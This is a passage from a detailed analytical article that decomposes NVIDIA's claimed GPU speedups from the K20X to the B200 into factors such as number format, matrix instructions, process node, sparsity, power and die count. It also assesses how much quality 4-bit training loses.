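| Process node | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies | | | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

The second product is 4,800, which Dally rounds to 5,000. In both versions, the process node accounts for only about 13% of the gain. NVIDIA has emphasized this result. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on the company's blog, Merritt presents it as evidence that engineers' ingenuity has replaced the physics of smaller transistors as the main source of gains.

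Comparing the two versions also shows the gain from the H100 to the B200. The smaller number format contributed a factor of 2, process improvements 1.2 and the second die 2, which multiply to 4.8. On Dally's figures, new instructions and sparsity contributed nothing. The smaller format and the second die each account for 44% of the gain on a log scale.

Dally measured the process node's contribution by performance per watt. Counting transistors instead would give it a different share. The spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the more meaningful measure of how much features shrank, fell by slightly less than a factor of 3. The names "28 nm" and "4 nm" imply a sevenfold reduction, but he told his audience in Singapore that those numbers are "a little bit made up".

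Dally's argument for the number format starts with long multiplication. To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 32-bit numbers have 32 × 32 = 1,024 such pairs of bits, and two 16-bit numbers have 256, so halving the bits cuts the work of multiplying to about a quarter. He counts a factor of 4 for the change from 32 to 16 bits and another 4 for the change to 8 bits, for a total of 16. In Singapore he described the change from 8 to 4 bits as "another almost 4x", which would bring the total to nearly 64, but his list has 32, so the last halving counts as a factor of 2.

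The simplest source of the gain is the B200's second die. Dally admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit" and said the gain for a single GPU is really 2,500-fold. A second die makes the package faster but doesn't get more work out of a given area of silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues also count a two-die package as one GPU, so their trend includes the same doubling at its end.

### How a matrix instruction saves energy

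Dally calls the idea behind the tensor core "complex instructions". Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction, then fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates that this uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an old 45 nm process, where a 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules. A chip that issues one instruction for each multiplication and addition therefore uses 20 times as much energy for preparation as for arithmetic.

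The remedy is to do more arithmetic per instruction. NVIDIA first introduced an instruction that performs four multiplications and four additions, then the tensor core's matrix instruction, which performs 64 of each. The preparation still costs about 30 picojoules each time:

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Preparation per unit of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition, 16-bit | 1.5 | 20 |
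| Four multiplications and additions | 6 | 5 |
| Matrix instruction, 16-bit | 110 | 0.27 |
| Matrix instruction, 8-bit integers | 160 | 0.19 |

The table above compares the energy used for preparation with the energy used for arithmetic alone in every row. Dally's slides do this only in the first two rows. Their figures for the last two rows, 22% and 16%, are shares of the total energy.

GPUs already used simple hardware to handle instructions. Dally estimates that the overhead of handling an instruction is about 100 times higher in an ordinary processor, because it predicts which instructions will come next and sometimes has to discard work. Matrix instructions make a GPU nearly as efficient as a chip built only for neural networks, while keeping it programmable. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, report that NVIDIA added the tensor core to the V100 only a few months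 before the design went to the factory.

Patel and Chen also describe how matrix instructions grew. At the level programmers work with, a matrix instruction on the V100 covers 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 multiplications. A typical one on the A100 covers 2,048, and the largest on the H100 covers 262,144. The share of energy that goes to preparation fell from 22% with the first matrix instruction to about 11% in the GPUs NVIDIA was shipping when Dally lectured in Singapore. The first matrix instruction had already removed most of the waste, so even far larger instructions could save little more.

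### Checking the factors

Three numbers in Dally's account come directly from data sheets: the total, the factor of 2 for sparsity and the factor of 2 for the second die. The data sheets list twice the speed for sparsity, but only programs whose zeros fit the required pattern can achieve it. Dally estimated the process factor from performance per watt and took the format factor from the theory of multiplication. He gives no derivation for the factor of 12.5 for complex instructions. It is exactly the result of dividing 1,000 by 16, 2.5 and 2, which suggests that he attributed to complex instructions whatever gain the other factors did not explain.

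Dally's factor of 32 for number formats looks too large as one factor in the gain in peak speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues' rule is that speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the three halvings from 32 to 4 bits should give a factor of 8. Dally's own chart supports the rule. It shows speed rising 2.1 times between the V100 and the Quadro RTX 8000, and the main change between their entries is from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Both GPUs have tensor cores and come from the same 16 nm generation.

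The speedup from halving the number of bits varies. The B300 is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, which shows that NVIDIA can favour one format when it designs the circuits. Across the chips in a 2023 report by Epoch AI, the average gain was below 2. Compared with the same chip's ordinary units running 32-bit numbers, tensor cores were on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. Going from 16 to 8 bits therefore brought a factor of about 1.6, and going from 8 to 4 bits a factor of about 1.4.

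Dally's theory of multiplication fits measurements by the engineer Mark Horowitz, which Dally includes in his slides. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, a ratio of 15.5. But the chip also has to move numbers, and Dally himself says that wires and memory use the same energy for every bit, whatever it represents. Halving the bits therefore only halves the energy needed to move a number. This is probably a large part of the reason that halving the bits doubles the speed, when the multipliers alone could allow a factor of 4.

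American export rules for AI chips also assume that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. They score a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the bits gets the same score in both formats. Adjusting Dally's total of 5,000 in this way means dividing it by 8. Removing the factor of 2 for sparsity as well leaves about 310, or 61% a year over twelve years. NVIDIA's figure is therefore compatible with the academic estimate, because 61% is close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62.3%, although their trend covers a longer period and still includes one halving of the number of bits.

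If the format factor is 8 and Dally's values for the process node, sparsity and the second die are correct, the remaining factor is 52, compared with his 12.5. The format's log share falls from 41% to 24%, and the remainder's rises from 30% to 46%. The remainder then covers matrix instructions and everything his list leaves out, such as higher power and additional arithmetic units.

The 12.5 doesn't match the energy figures either. With single 16-bit operations, the chip uses 21 units of energy in total for every unit used for arithmetic. With 8-bit matrix instructions it uses 1.19, a ratio of about 18. This doesn't prove the 12.5 wrong, because a saving in energy needn't produce an equal gain in speed, but the number can't have come from the energy argument.

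A deeper difficulty is that the format and the instructions depend on each other, like the chip and the program in the earlier example. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, and in Horowitz's measurements a 32-bit multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules. If preparation costs 30 picojoules in every case, the energy per operation in picojoules is:

| | One multiplication and addition per instruction | 64 per instruction |
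|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17.3 | 2.5 |
| 16-bit | 15.8 | 1.1 |

The 32-bit matrix instruction in the top right is hypothetical, but the other figures come from Dally's slides. Changing the format first cuts energy by a factor of only 1.1, because preparation uses most of the energy. The matrix instruction then cuts it by a factor of 14. In the opposite order, the matrix instruction gives a factor of 6.8 and the format 2.3, and the total is about 16 either way. Averaging over both orders gives 1.6 for the format and 9.9 for the instruction, so the format accounts for 17% of this step's gain on a log scale. Dally counts the same change of format as a factor of 4. Later halvings of the number of bits saved proportionally more, because matrix instructions had by then made arithmetic the main use of energy.

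The list doesn't include power. The 2024 slides show a 5,000-fold rise in speed and a 1,250-fold rise in efficiency, meaning work per unit of energy, so power consumption must have risen about fourfold. Using two dies instead of one accounts for roughly a factor of 2. The other factor of 2 is higher power per die, which Dally doesn't mention.

His factors leave out the rise in power. The format, instructions, process and sparsity are all supposed to save energy, so their product should match the gain in efficiency. They multiply to 32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 = 2,400, but efficiency on the same slides rose only 1,250-fold. Some of these factors must therefore be too high, by a combined factor of 1.9, and the excess covers some of the gain that came from higher power. On a log scale, the fourfold rise in power accounts for 16% of the 5,000-fold gain in performance, slightly more than the process node.

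Even the 1,250-fold gain depends on changing formats. It equals growth of about 81% a year, while Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports half that rate for leading GPUs and similar chips from several manufacturers.

One can avoid most of these assumptions by using only listed speeds. The H100 still has ordinary 32-bit units like those of the K20X, so its data sheet fills in the intermediate steps:

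| | Trillion operations per second | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, ordinary 32-bit units | 3.94 | | |
| H100, ordinary 32-bit units | 67 | 17 | 41% |
| H100, tensor cores, TF32 | 495 | 7.4 | 29% |
| H100, tensor cores, 8-bit | 1,980 | 4 | 20% |
| H100, tensor cores, 8-bit with sparsity | 3,960 | 2 | 10% |

The order of the steps still matters, and the 7.4 includes some gain from a smaller format, because TF32 has only 19 bits. Even so, this division differs greatly from Dally's, with the number format's share about half of what he gives it. The largest factor is the 17-fold rise in the speed of ordinary 32-bit units, which involved neither a new format nor a matrix instruction. Dally's only entry that could account for this rise is the 2.5 for the process node, which leaves a factor of nearly 7 to explain. The obvious candidates are larger chips, higher power, faster clocks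 and a higher transistor count than performance per watt would suggest.

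## How much did smaller transistors, larger chips and more power contribute?

The 17-fold rise in the combined speed of the ordinary 32-bit units came from more units and a faster clock. The K20X has 2,688 of these units, according to NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (2013). The H100 has 16,896, or 6.3 times as many, and runs them at 2.7 times the clock speed. The additional units needed more transistors, which NVIDIA fit in partly by making the transistors smaller and partly by making the chips bigger. The chips also use more power. How much of the gain came from manufacturing depends on which of these changes one counts as manufacturing.

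### Counting every transistor

Manufacturing's estimated contribution is largest when it includes the whole transistor budget, which is the number of transistors times the clock speed. The table gives clock speeds in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second.

| GPU | Process node | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Clock speed (GHz) | Power limit (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
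| K20X | 28 nm | 7.1 | 561 | 0.73 | 235 |
| M40 | 28 nm | 8.0 | 601 | 1.11 | 250 |
| P100 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 1.48 | 300 |
| V100 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 1.53 | 300 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 1.41 | 400 |
| H100 | "4N" | 80 | 814 | about 1.85 | 700 |
| B200 | "N4P" | 208 | two dies | 1.85 (assumed) | about 940 |

Most of these figures come from white papers and articles that NVIDIA published with the V100 (2017), A100 (2020) and H100 (2022). The K20X's die area and the H100's power limit come from the hardware database TechPowerUp. The H100's clock speed is inferred from its listed peak tensor-core throughput. The B200's clock speed is assumed to be the same as the H100's, and its power is inferred from Dally's slides.

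Multiplying transistors by clock speed, and comparing the result with the speeds in Dally's chart, gives these gains over the K20X:

| GPU | Total gain in speed | Transistors × clock speed | Remainder (design and number format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| P100 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| V100 | 32 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| A100 | 317 | 15 | 22 |
| H100 | 1,015 | 28 | 36 |
| B200 | 5,076 | 74 | 69 |

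Until 2016, the transistor budget accounts for nearly all of the gain. The part it doesn't account for first becomes large with the V100, which introduced tensor cores. Over the full period, the transistor budget accounts for about 50% of the gain on a log scale, while Dally's process factor accounts for 13%.

This method probably gives manufacturing too much credit. It assumes that a chip speeds up in proportion to its transistor count, but achieving that speedup requires design work. It also counts inactive transistors. Only 108 of the 128 streaming multiprocessors on the A100's die are active, and 132 of the 144 on the H100's.

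### Density, die area and clock speed

The H100's factor of 28 is the product of three changes. It has 7.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the K20X, its die is 1.45 times as large, and its clock is 2.5 times as fast. On a log scale, density accounts for 30% of the total 1,015-fold gain, clock speed for 13% and die area for 5%.

The names of the process nodes suggest a much greater increase in density. If features had shrunk from 28 to 4 nm, 49 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. A 7.8-fold rise in density means that lengths shrank by a factor of about 2.8, which is consistent with Dally's figure of slightly less than 3 for the spacing of the wires. Moving from the P100's "16 nm" to the V100's "12 nm" should have raised density by 78%, but the chips' densities differ by only 3%. Nearly all of the V100's extra transistors came from its larger die, which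 has a third more area.

Process names are also inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* explains that "4N" means 4 nm for NVIDIA and differs from the N4 process that the manufacturer, TSMC, offers to other customers. TechPowerUp, however, lists 4N as a 5 nm process. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) used only TSMC chips to study density, because manufacturers tend to measure node sizes differently.

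Die area stopped growing in 2017. The largest die that lithography machines can print is about 858 mm², according to a magazine article on Readly (2024), and the V100, A100 and H100 all come close to that. According to the article, the B200 has a second die because its newer process gave only a limited gain in density. The B200 must still be at least 23% denser than the H100, because its two dies, each at most 858 mm², hold 208 billion transistors.

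Clock speed was more important in earlier GPUs. Sun and colleagues collected data on 1,929 GPUs released since 2000 and concluded that rising clock speed was the main reason their performance grew. Clock speed tripled from about 0.6 to 1.8 GHz, with the biggest jump in 2016. Over the same years, the power limits of the top models rose from around 150 to 300 watts, and the largest dies grew.

They drew this conclusion from the separate trends and didn't calculate shares, but NVIDIA's data-centre chips support it. From the K20X to the P100, 32-bit speed rose 2.7-fold. The clock speed doubled while the number of units grew by a third, so clock speed accounts for 71% of the gain on a log scale. From the P100 to the H100, it accounts for only 16%.

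Part of that early rise in clock speed reversed a design choice. NVIDIA had given Kepler, the K20X's generation, a clock about half as fast as its predecessor's (HPCwire, 2012). According to *Inside Kepler* (Nyland and Jones, 2012), doing the same work at half the clock speed took 1.8 times the area for logic circuits, but those circuits used 10% less power, and the circuits that distribute the clock signal used half as much power as before. Because NVIDIA used more transistors to save power, growth in clock speed measured from the K20X overstates how much the transistors themselves improved.

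### Why performance per watt gives a smaller factor

For the step from the K20X to the H100, Dally credits the process node with a factor of 2.5, while the transistor budget gives 28, about 11 times as much. Dally's factor is the increase in work a circuit does per unit of energy when it is made on a newer process. It leaves out the H100's higher power limit, which is 3 times the K20X's. Accounting for that leaves a factor of 3.8 between the two estimates to explain.

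The likely explanation is that most of the H100's transistors are idle at any moment. If they switched as often as the K20X's, and each step took 2.5 times less energy, the chip would draw about 2,700 watts, well above its 700-watt limit. For instance, a program that keeps the tensor cores busy uses few of the 64-bit units, and the chip can save power by stopping the clock signal to idle circuits. Engineers call the part of a chip that has to stay off "dark silicon". It can still be useful because designers can include fast circuits for several kinds of work, even though the chip can't run them all at once.

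GPUs needed more power because Dennard scaling had ended, so shrinking a circuit no longer reduced its power in proportion to its area. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that moving a circuit from 12 to 5 nm reduces its area to 22% of the original but its power only to 43%. A chip of the same size filled with the smaller circuits would therefore use about twice as much power. NVIDIA raised the power limit by a similar factor, from 300 watts for the V100 to 700 for the H100.

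Speed rises less than in proportion to power. In one NVIDIA example, the V100 reaches 75 to 85% of its full performance on 50 to 60% of its power. The plug-in version of the H100, limited to 350 watts, delivers 65% of the 700-watt version's performance across ten applications, according to NVIDIA. It also has fewer active multiprocessors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of power. If power explained the whole difference, doubling it would raise performance about 1.5-fold, and tripling it would double performance. The higher power limit would then have a log share of 10% in the gain from the K20X to the H100, compared with 16% if speed rose in proportion to power.

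Dally's factor is the better guide to how much a new manufacturing process alone would improve performance when the electricity supply is fixed. The transistor budget helps show how much design contributed. A chip with the K20X's budget that used its transistors as well as the H100 does would reach about 140 trillion operations per second, 36 times the K20X's speed but only 1/28 of the H100's. Neither number is an estimate of how fast GPUs would have become if manufacturing had stopped at 28 nm, because NVIDIA could still have made larger dies and raised clock speeds and power limits.

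We can check Dally's figure of 2.5 for the manufacturing process against the ordinary 32-bit units, whose number format did not change. Their speed per watt of the chip's power limit rose 5.7-fold from the K20X to the H100, doubling every four years. Sun and colleagues found a doubling every three to four years in the GPUs they studied. If the process contributed a factor of 2.5, other improvements must have contributed a factor of about 2.3, even without tensor cores.

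### The accelerator wall

The most thorough attempt to separate manufacturing from design is by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). An accelerator is a chip specialised for one kind of work, such as a GPU. As in their blog post, they count whatever the physical resources don't explain as specialization:

gain in performance = gain from physical resources × gain in chip specialization return

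They built their physical model from the data sheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs. Where a manufacturer didn't publish a transistor count, they estimated it from the die area A in square millimetres and the node size L in nanometres:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (A / L²)^0.877

The exponent is below 1, so doubling the area increases the number of transistors by only about 84%. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute this to the difficulty of using all of a large chip. They took the speed and energy use of transistors at each node from published scaling equations and an industry forecast.

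The model also limits how many transistors can be active at a given power. With P as the power limit in watts, the fitted curves for billions of active transistors times clock speed in GHz are:

- 32 to 28 nm: 0.11 × P^0.729
- 10 to 5 nm (a projection): 2.15 × P^0.402

At the K20X's 235 watts, the older curve gives 5.9 and the newer one 19.3, a gain of 3.3 times, which is close to Dally's figure. Raising the newer chip's limit to 700 watts increases the gain to only 5.1 times. The H100's full transistor budget is 148 on this scale, about five times what the newer curve allows at 700 watts. Either most of its transistors are idle or the projection was too pessimistic, and probably both.

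Fuchs and Wentzlaff then applied the model to four kinds of chip:

| Chips | Gain in performance | Gain in specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated Bitcoin-mining chips | 510 | 1.7 |
| Video decoders | 64 | below 1 for the best chips |
| GPUs running video games | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Reconfigurable chips running image-recognition networks | 9 to 24 | up to 6 |

In Bitcoin mining, physical improvements account for 92% of the gain on a log scale. Manufacturers of mining chips moved from 110 to 28 nm in 15 months, faster than the designs improved. For GPUs, Fuchs and Wentzlaff used results from 24 games and found that NVIDIA's 16 nm chips of 2016 used their transistors about as well as its 65 nm chips had. The first design on each new node usually used its transistors less well than later designs on the old node, but this improved as engineers gained experience with the new one.

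They expect diminishing returns because there are only so many ways to build a given calculation into hardware. Designers can simplify circuits, run many copies in parallel, or add circuits for particular steps. Parallel copies need more transistors, so that method depends on manufacturing. It also stops helping when the remaining steps depend on each other's results. The extreme form of a specialised circuit is a table that stores every possible answer. Even for two 16-bit inputs, such a table needs 2³², or about 4.3 billion, entries.

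Fuchs and Wentzlaff write in Computer Architecture Today that a calculation has to be stable and widely used to justify designing a chip for it, but engineers soon find a nearly optimal design for such calculations. Further gains then depend on better transistors, and when transistors stop improving, the chips hit what they call the "accelerator wall". Their paper assumed that 5 nm would be the last node and projected that GPUs would run games only 1.4 to 2.5 times faster than the best ones then available.

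### What tensor cores did to the prediction

The GPUs in the gaming study didn't have tensor cores, but the V100, released a year after the last of them, did. Comparing it with the P100 comes close to isolating the effect of design on AI performance, because the two had almost the same transistor density and clock speed and the same 300-watt limit. OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018), a workshop presentation, lists gains of 12-fold in peak training speed, 1.5-fold in 32-bit speed and 1.2-fold in memory bandwidth. The 12-fold figure compares 16-bit multiplication on the V100's tensor cores with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. In NVIDIA's matrix multiplication tests, the V100 was more than 9 times as fast on that same comparison, and up to 1.8 times as fast when both chips used 32-bit multiplication.

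Comparing 16-bit speed per transistor, without sparsity, is a fairer test of chip design. The V100 delivers 4.1 times the P100's speed per transistor, the A100 4.4 times, the H100 7.2 times and the B200 6.2 times. Tensor cores quadrupled speed per transistor in a single generation, and it rose by a further factor of about 1.5 over the next seven years.

This fits a pattern that Fuchs and Wentzlaff observed in Bitcoin mining, where moving to a new kind of chip brought one large gain that later designs didn't repeat. From the V100 to the B200, the remainder in the transistor accounting still grew about 13-fold. Smaller number formats and sparsity contributed a factor of 8.9, and all other design changes contributed a factor of 1.5.

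For a calculation that stays the same, the prediction of diminishing returns has therefore held up fairly well. Advertised AI speed has grown much faster than the prediction would suggest, because AI developers accepted a different calculation, one that uses fewer bits per number and more zeros. Fuchs and Wentzlaff didn't forecast advertised AI speed. They noted that returns in deep learning were still improving and expected them to level off as the field matured. They also assumed a power limit of 345 watts for the final GPU, about half the H100's limit.

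### Can a 12 nm design match a 5 nm chip?

*Defying Moore* examines how much a newer node would help if the design stayed the same. This matters in practice because American export controls restrict China's access to chips and manufacturing at 7 nm and below.

The article divides a program's running time into three parts, limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays:

speedup = 1 / (r_c / s_c + r_bw / s_bw + r_l / s_l)

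Each r is the fraction of time that a part takes on the old chip, and each s is how much faster the new node makes it. Going from 12 to 3 nm allows 6.7 times as much arithmetic hardware in the same area and a clock about 2.2 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. Memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the node, so s_bw is 1. For large language models, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory 26% and delays 10%. The three terms are then about 0.04, 0.26 and 0.04, and the speedup is 2.9. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, the speedup would be only 1 / 0.26, or 3.8.

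The result depends heavily on the fractions. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory the rest, the same formula would give a speedup of 6.2. The article tests the formula by predicting the A100's gain over the V100 on six standard AI programs. The predicted gains are 1.8 to 2.4, and the measured gains are 1.2 to 2.2. But the predictions use the two chips' actual peak speeds and bandwidths, which already reflect changes in design, so the test supports how the formula combines the three parts but not the estimate of what a new node contributes.

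The article then proposes a 12 nm chip called Galileo, which exists only as a computer model. Galileo leaves out GPU features that AI programs rarely need, such as 64-bit arithmetic and very large register files, which hold numbers for immediate use. Its memory system sends data to the arithmetic units without waiting for a request. One version has about the same peak speed as the 7 nm A100 on a 498 mm² die, roughly 60% of the A100's area. In the model, this version trains networks 2.2 times as fast as the A100 and runs them 2.5 times as fast. Because the peak speeds are nearly equal, the gain comes from achieving a larger fraction of the peak.

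A larger version is 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast at running models. It is slower at training the language model BERT, where the H100 benefits from 8-bit arithmetic. The comparison uses the 350-watt H100. If that card delivers 65% of the 700-watt version's performance on these programs too, Galileo would reach only about 70% of the faster H100's training speed and 90% of its speed at running models.

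These results make it plausible that a specialised design could make up for being one or two manufacturing generations behind, but they compare a simulated chip with commercial ones. Galileo would also need software as good as NVIDIA's. According to the article, it becomes harder for design to match raw computing power as transistors become more plentiful. At 12 nm, a Galileo with the peak speed of even the 350-watt H100 would be too large to print as a single die.

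## Are low-precision arithmetic and sparsity hardware gains or algorithmic ones?

A chip's 4-bit circuits are useful only if a model still works well with 4-bit numbers, and its sparsity circuits only if the model can do without half its parameters. In his accounts, Dally attributes both gains to the chip, with a factor of 16 or 32 for number formats and 2 for sparsity. But researchers spent years learning to train models that tolerate low-precision arithmetic, so part of the gain arguably belongs to algorithms. Models can still lose quality, and then they need extra training to make up for it.

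### Range and rounding error

Formats such as FP16 are a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of values, and more mantissa bits put the values closer together. BF16 also has 16 bits, with more exponent bits and fewer mantissa bits than FP16.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Largest rounding error |
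|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00000006 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.4% |
| FP8 (the E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 6% |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 20% |

With m mantissa bits, the largest rounding error is 1 / (2^(m+1) + 1) of the true value, except near zero, where it is larger. The positive FP4 values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so rounding 5 to either 4 or 6 changes it by a fifth.

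Most parameters are much smaller than 0.5, so FP4 needs a scale factor that a group of values shares. Take four parameters: 0.06, −0.21, 0.33 and 1.2. Dividing the largest by 6, the top FP4 value, gives a scale factor of 0.2. The chip stores each parameter divided by 0.2 and rounded, and multiplies by 0.2 again when it uses them:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
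| Divided by 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.05 | 1.65 | 6 |
| Nearest FP4 value | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Multiplied by 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The largest parameter is unchanged, but the smallest is off by two thirds. If the last parameter were 12 instead of 1.2, the scale factor would be 2 and the other three would become zero. NVIDIA warns developers about this effect of outliers.

Small groups limit the damage from an outlier, because it affects only the values that share its scale factor. The industry-standard format MXFP4 has one scale factor for every 32 values, and each scale factor must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16 values and stores it in FP8, which allows a closer fit. In the example, MXFP4 would typically round the scale factor up to 0.25, which turns 1.2 into 1.0 and 0.06 into zero. Dally notes in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits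 per value when its scale factors are included.

Dally also recommends clipping, which means choosing a scale factor too small for the outliers so that the other values get finer steps. He estimates that clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. That benefit may not carry over to training. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that clipping made individual calculations more accurate but didn't improve the training run as a whole.

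### How each format became usable

In the forward pass of each training step, the model predicts the next token, and the program calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. In the backward pass, the program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how changing that parameter would affect the loss. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly.

Many gradients are too small for FP16, so they become zero. Loss scaling solves this by multiplying the loss by a large number, such as 1,024, before the backward pass. This makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, so the program divides the gradients by 1,024 in a more precise format before it adjusts the parameters.

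Rounding can also erase small adjustments to the parameters. Near 1, FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it unchanged, no matter how many times the program repeats the addition. Programs therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32, adjust that copy, and round it to 16 bits for the multiplications. BF16 has about the same range as FP32 and usually needs no loss scaling, but developers still use FP32 master copies, even in 4-bit training.

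The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that 8-bit training works for the largest models. NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) uses an FP8 method based on DeepSeek's as its baseline. FP8 has so little range that one scale factor rarely suits a whole matrix, so this method uses a separate one for each block of 128 × 128 parameters and for each run of 128 gradients or activations (the intermediate results that pass between a model's layers).

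The 4-bit training method in the same report keeps about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, in BF16. It scales parameters in square blocks of 16 × 16 because the backward pass uses the transpose of each matrix, and scaling by rows would give the two passes slightly different parameters. It also uses a Hadamard transform, which takes sums and differences to spread outliers over neighbouring values, so that the pair 8 and 0, for example, becomes 5.7 and 5.7. The method transforms both matrices in a multiplication, so the effect cancels out in the result.

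Gradients also need stochastic rounding. Ordinary rounding always turns 1.2 into 1, and such errors can build up over many steps. Stochastic rounding turns 1.2 into 1 60% of the time and into 1.5 40% of the time, so the average is still 1.2. In NVIDIA's tests, removing any of these methods made the results worse, and training failed when every layer used 4-bit numbers.

### How much quality 4-bit training loses

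NVIDIA tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 baseline for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were nearly identical at 62.58% and 62.62%. The average score on programming tasks fell from 59.5% to 56.7%.

The close match on MMLU-Pro is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores vary between repeats of the same training method. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model three times each with the same 4-bit method. MMLU-Pro scores differed between repeats by 6% for one model and 10% for the other, while final training loss differed by less than 0.1%. Loss is therefore a much better measure for detecting small differences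 between formats.

NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Super uses 12 billion and Ultra uses 55 billion.

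To estimate the loss gap for Ultra, NVIDIA took copies of the model at three points in training, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. The true gap may be larger, because each copy started from parameters that 4-bit training had produced. NVIDIA did not train a full BF16 model for comparison. The last copy showed the smallest gap, 0.03%, when both versions were becoming unstable. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the instability, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not its only cause.

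By the end of training, 7% of Super's parameters had gradients of exactly zero, a side effect of coarse rounding. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and switching back to BF16 removed the excess.

Agrusa and colleagues combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods and reduced the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The smaller model still failed after about 300 billion tokens if every layer used 4-bit numbers. The methods' ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. This is a reason for caution about shorter experiments, such as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) and Wang and colleagues' work at the chipmaker AMD.

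| Experiment | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 | 10,000 | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 (55 active) | 20,000 | short BF16 runs | below 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 | 1,000 | BF16 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 (3 active) | 1,000 | BF16 | below 0.81% |
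| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 | 160 | BF16 | 0.87 to 2.88% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 1 | 20 | BF16 | 1.40% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | about 2 | BF16 | 0.2% |

Closing a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of training. NVIDIA compared its two 4-bit options on a model with 8 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Blackwell runs both formats at the same peak speed, so their peak speeds on a data sheet don't reflect this difference.

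If closing each percentage point of the loss gap takes 36% more tokens, closing NVFP4's own gap of 1.5% would take about 60% more. NVIDIA lists 4-bit multiplication on its GB200 at four times the speed of BF16. With 15% of the work still in BF16, the speedup is at most 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/4), or 2.8, and the extra tokens reduce it to about 1.7. This is no better than the 1.8-fold speedup that *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) assumes for 8-bit training. With a gap of 0.4%, the same calculation gives 2.4. The 36% figure comes from a single experiment, but it shows that 4-bit training can lose most of its advantage over 8-bit training unless the loss gap is small.

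### What scaling laws say about fewer bits

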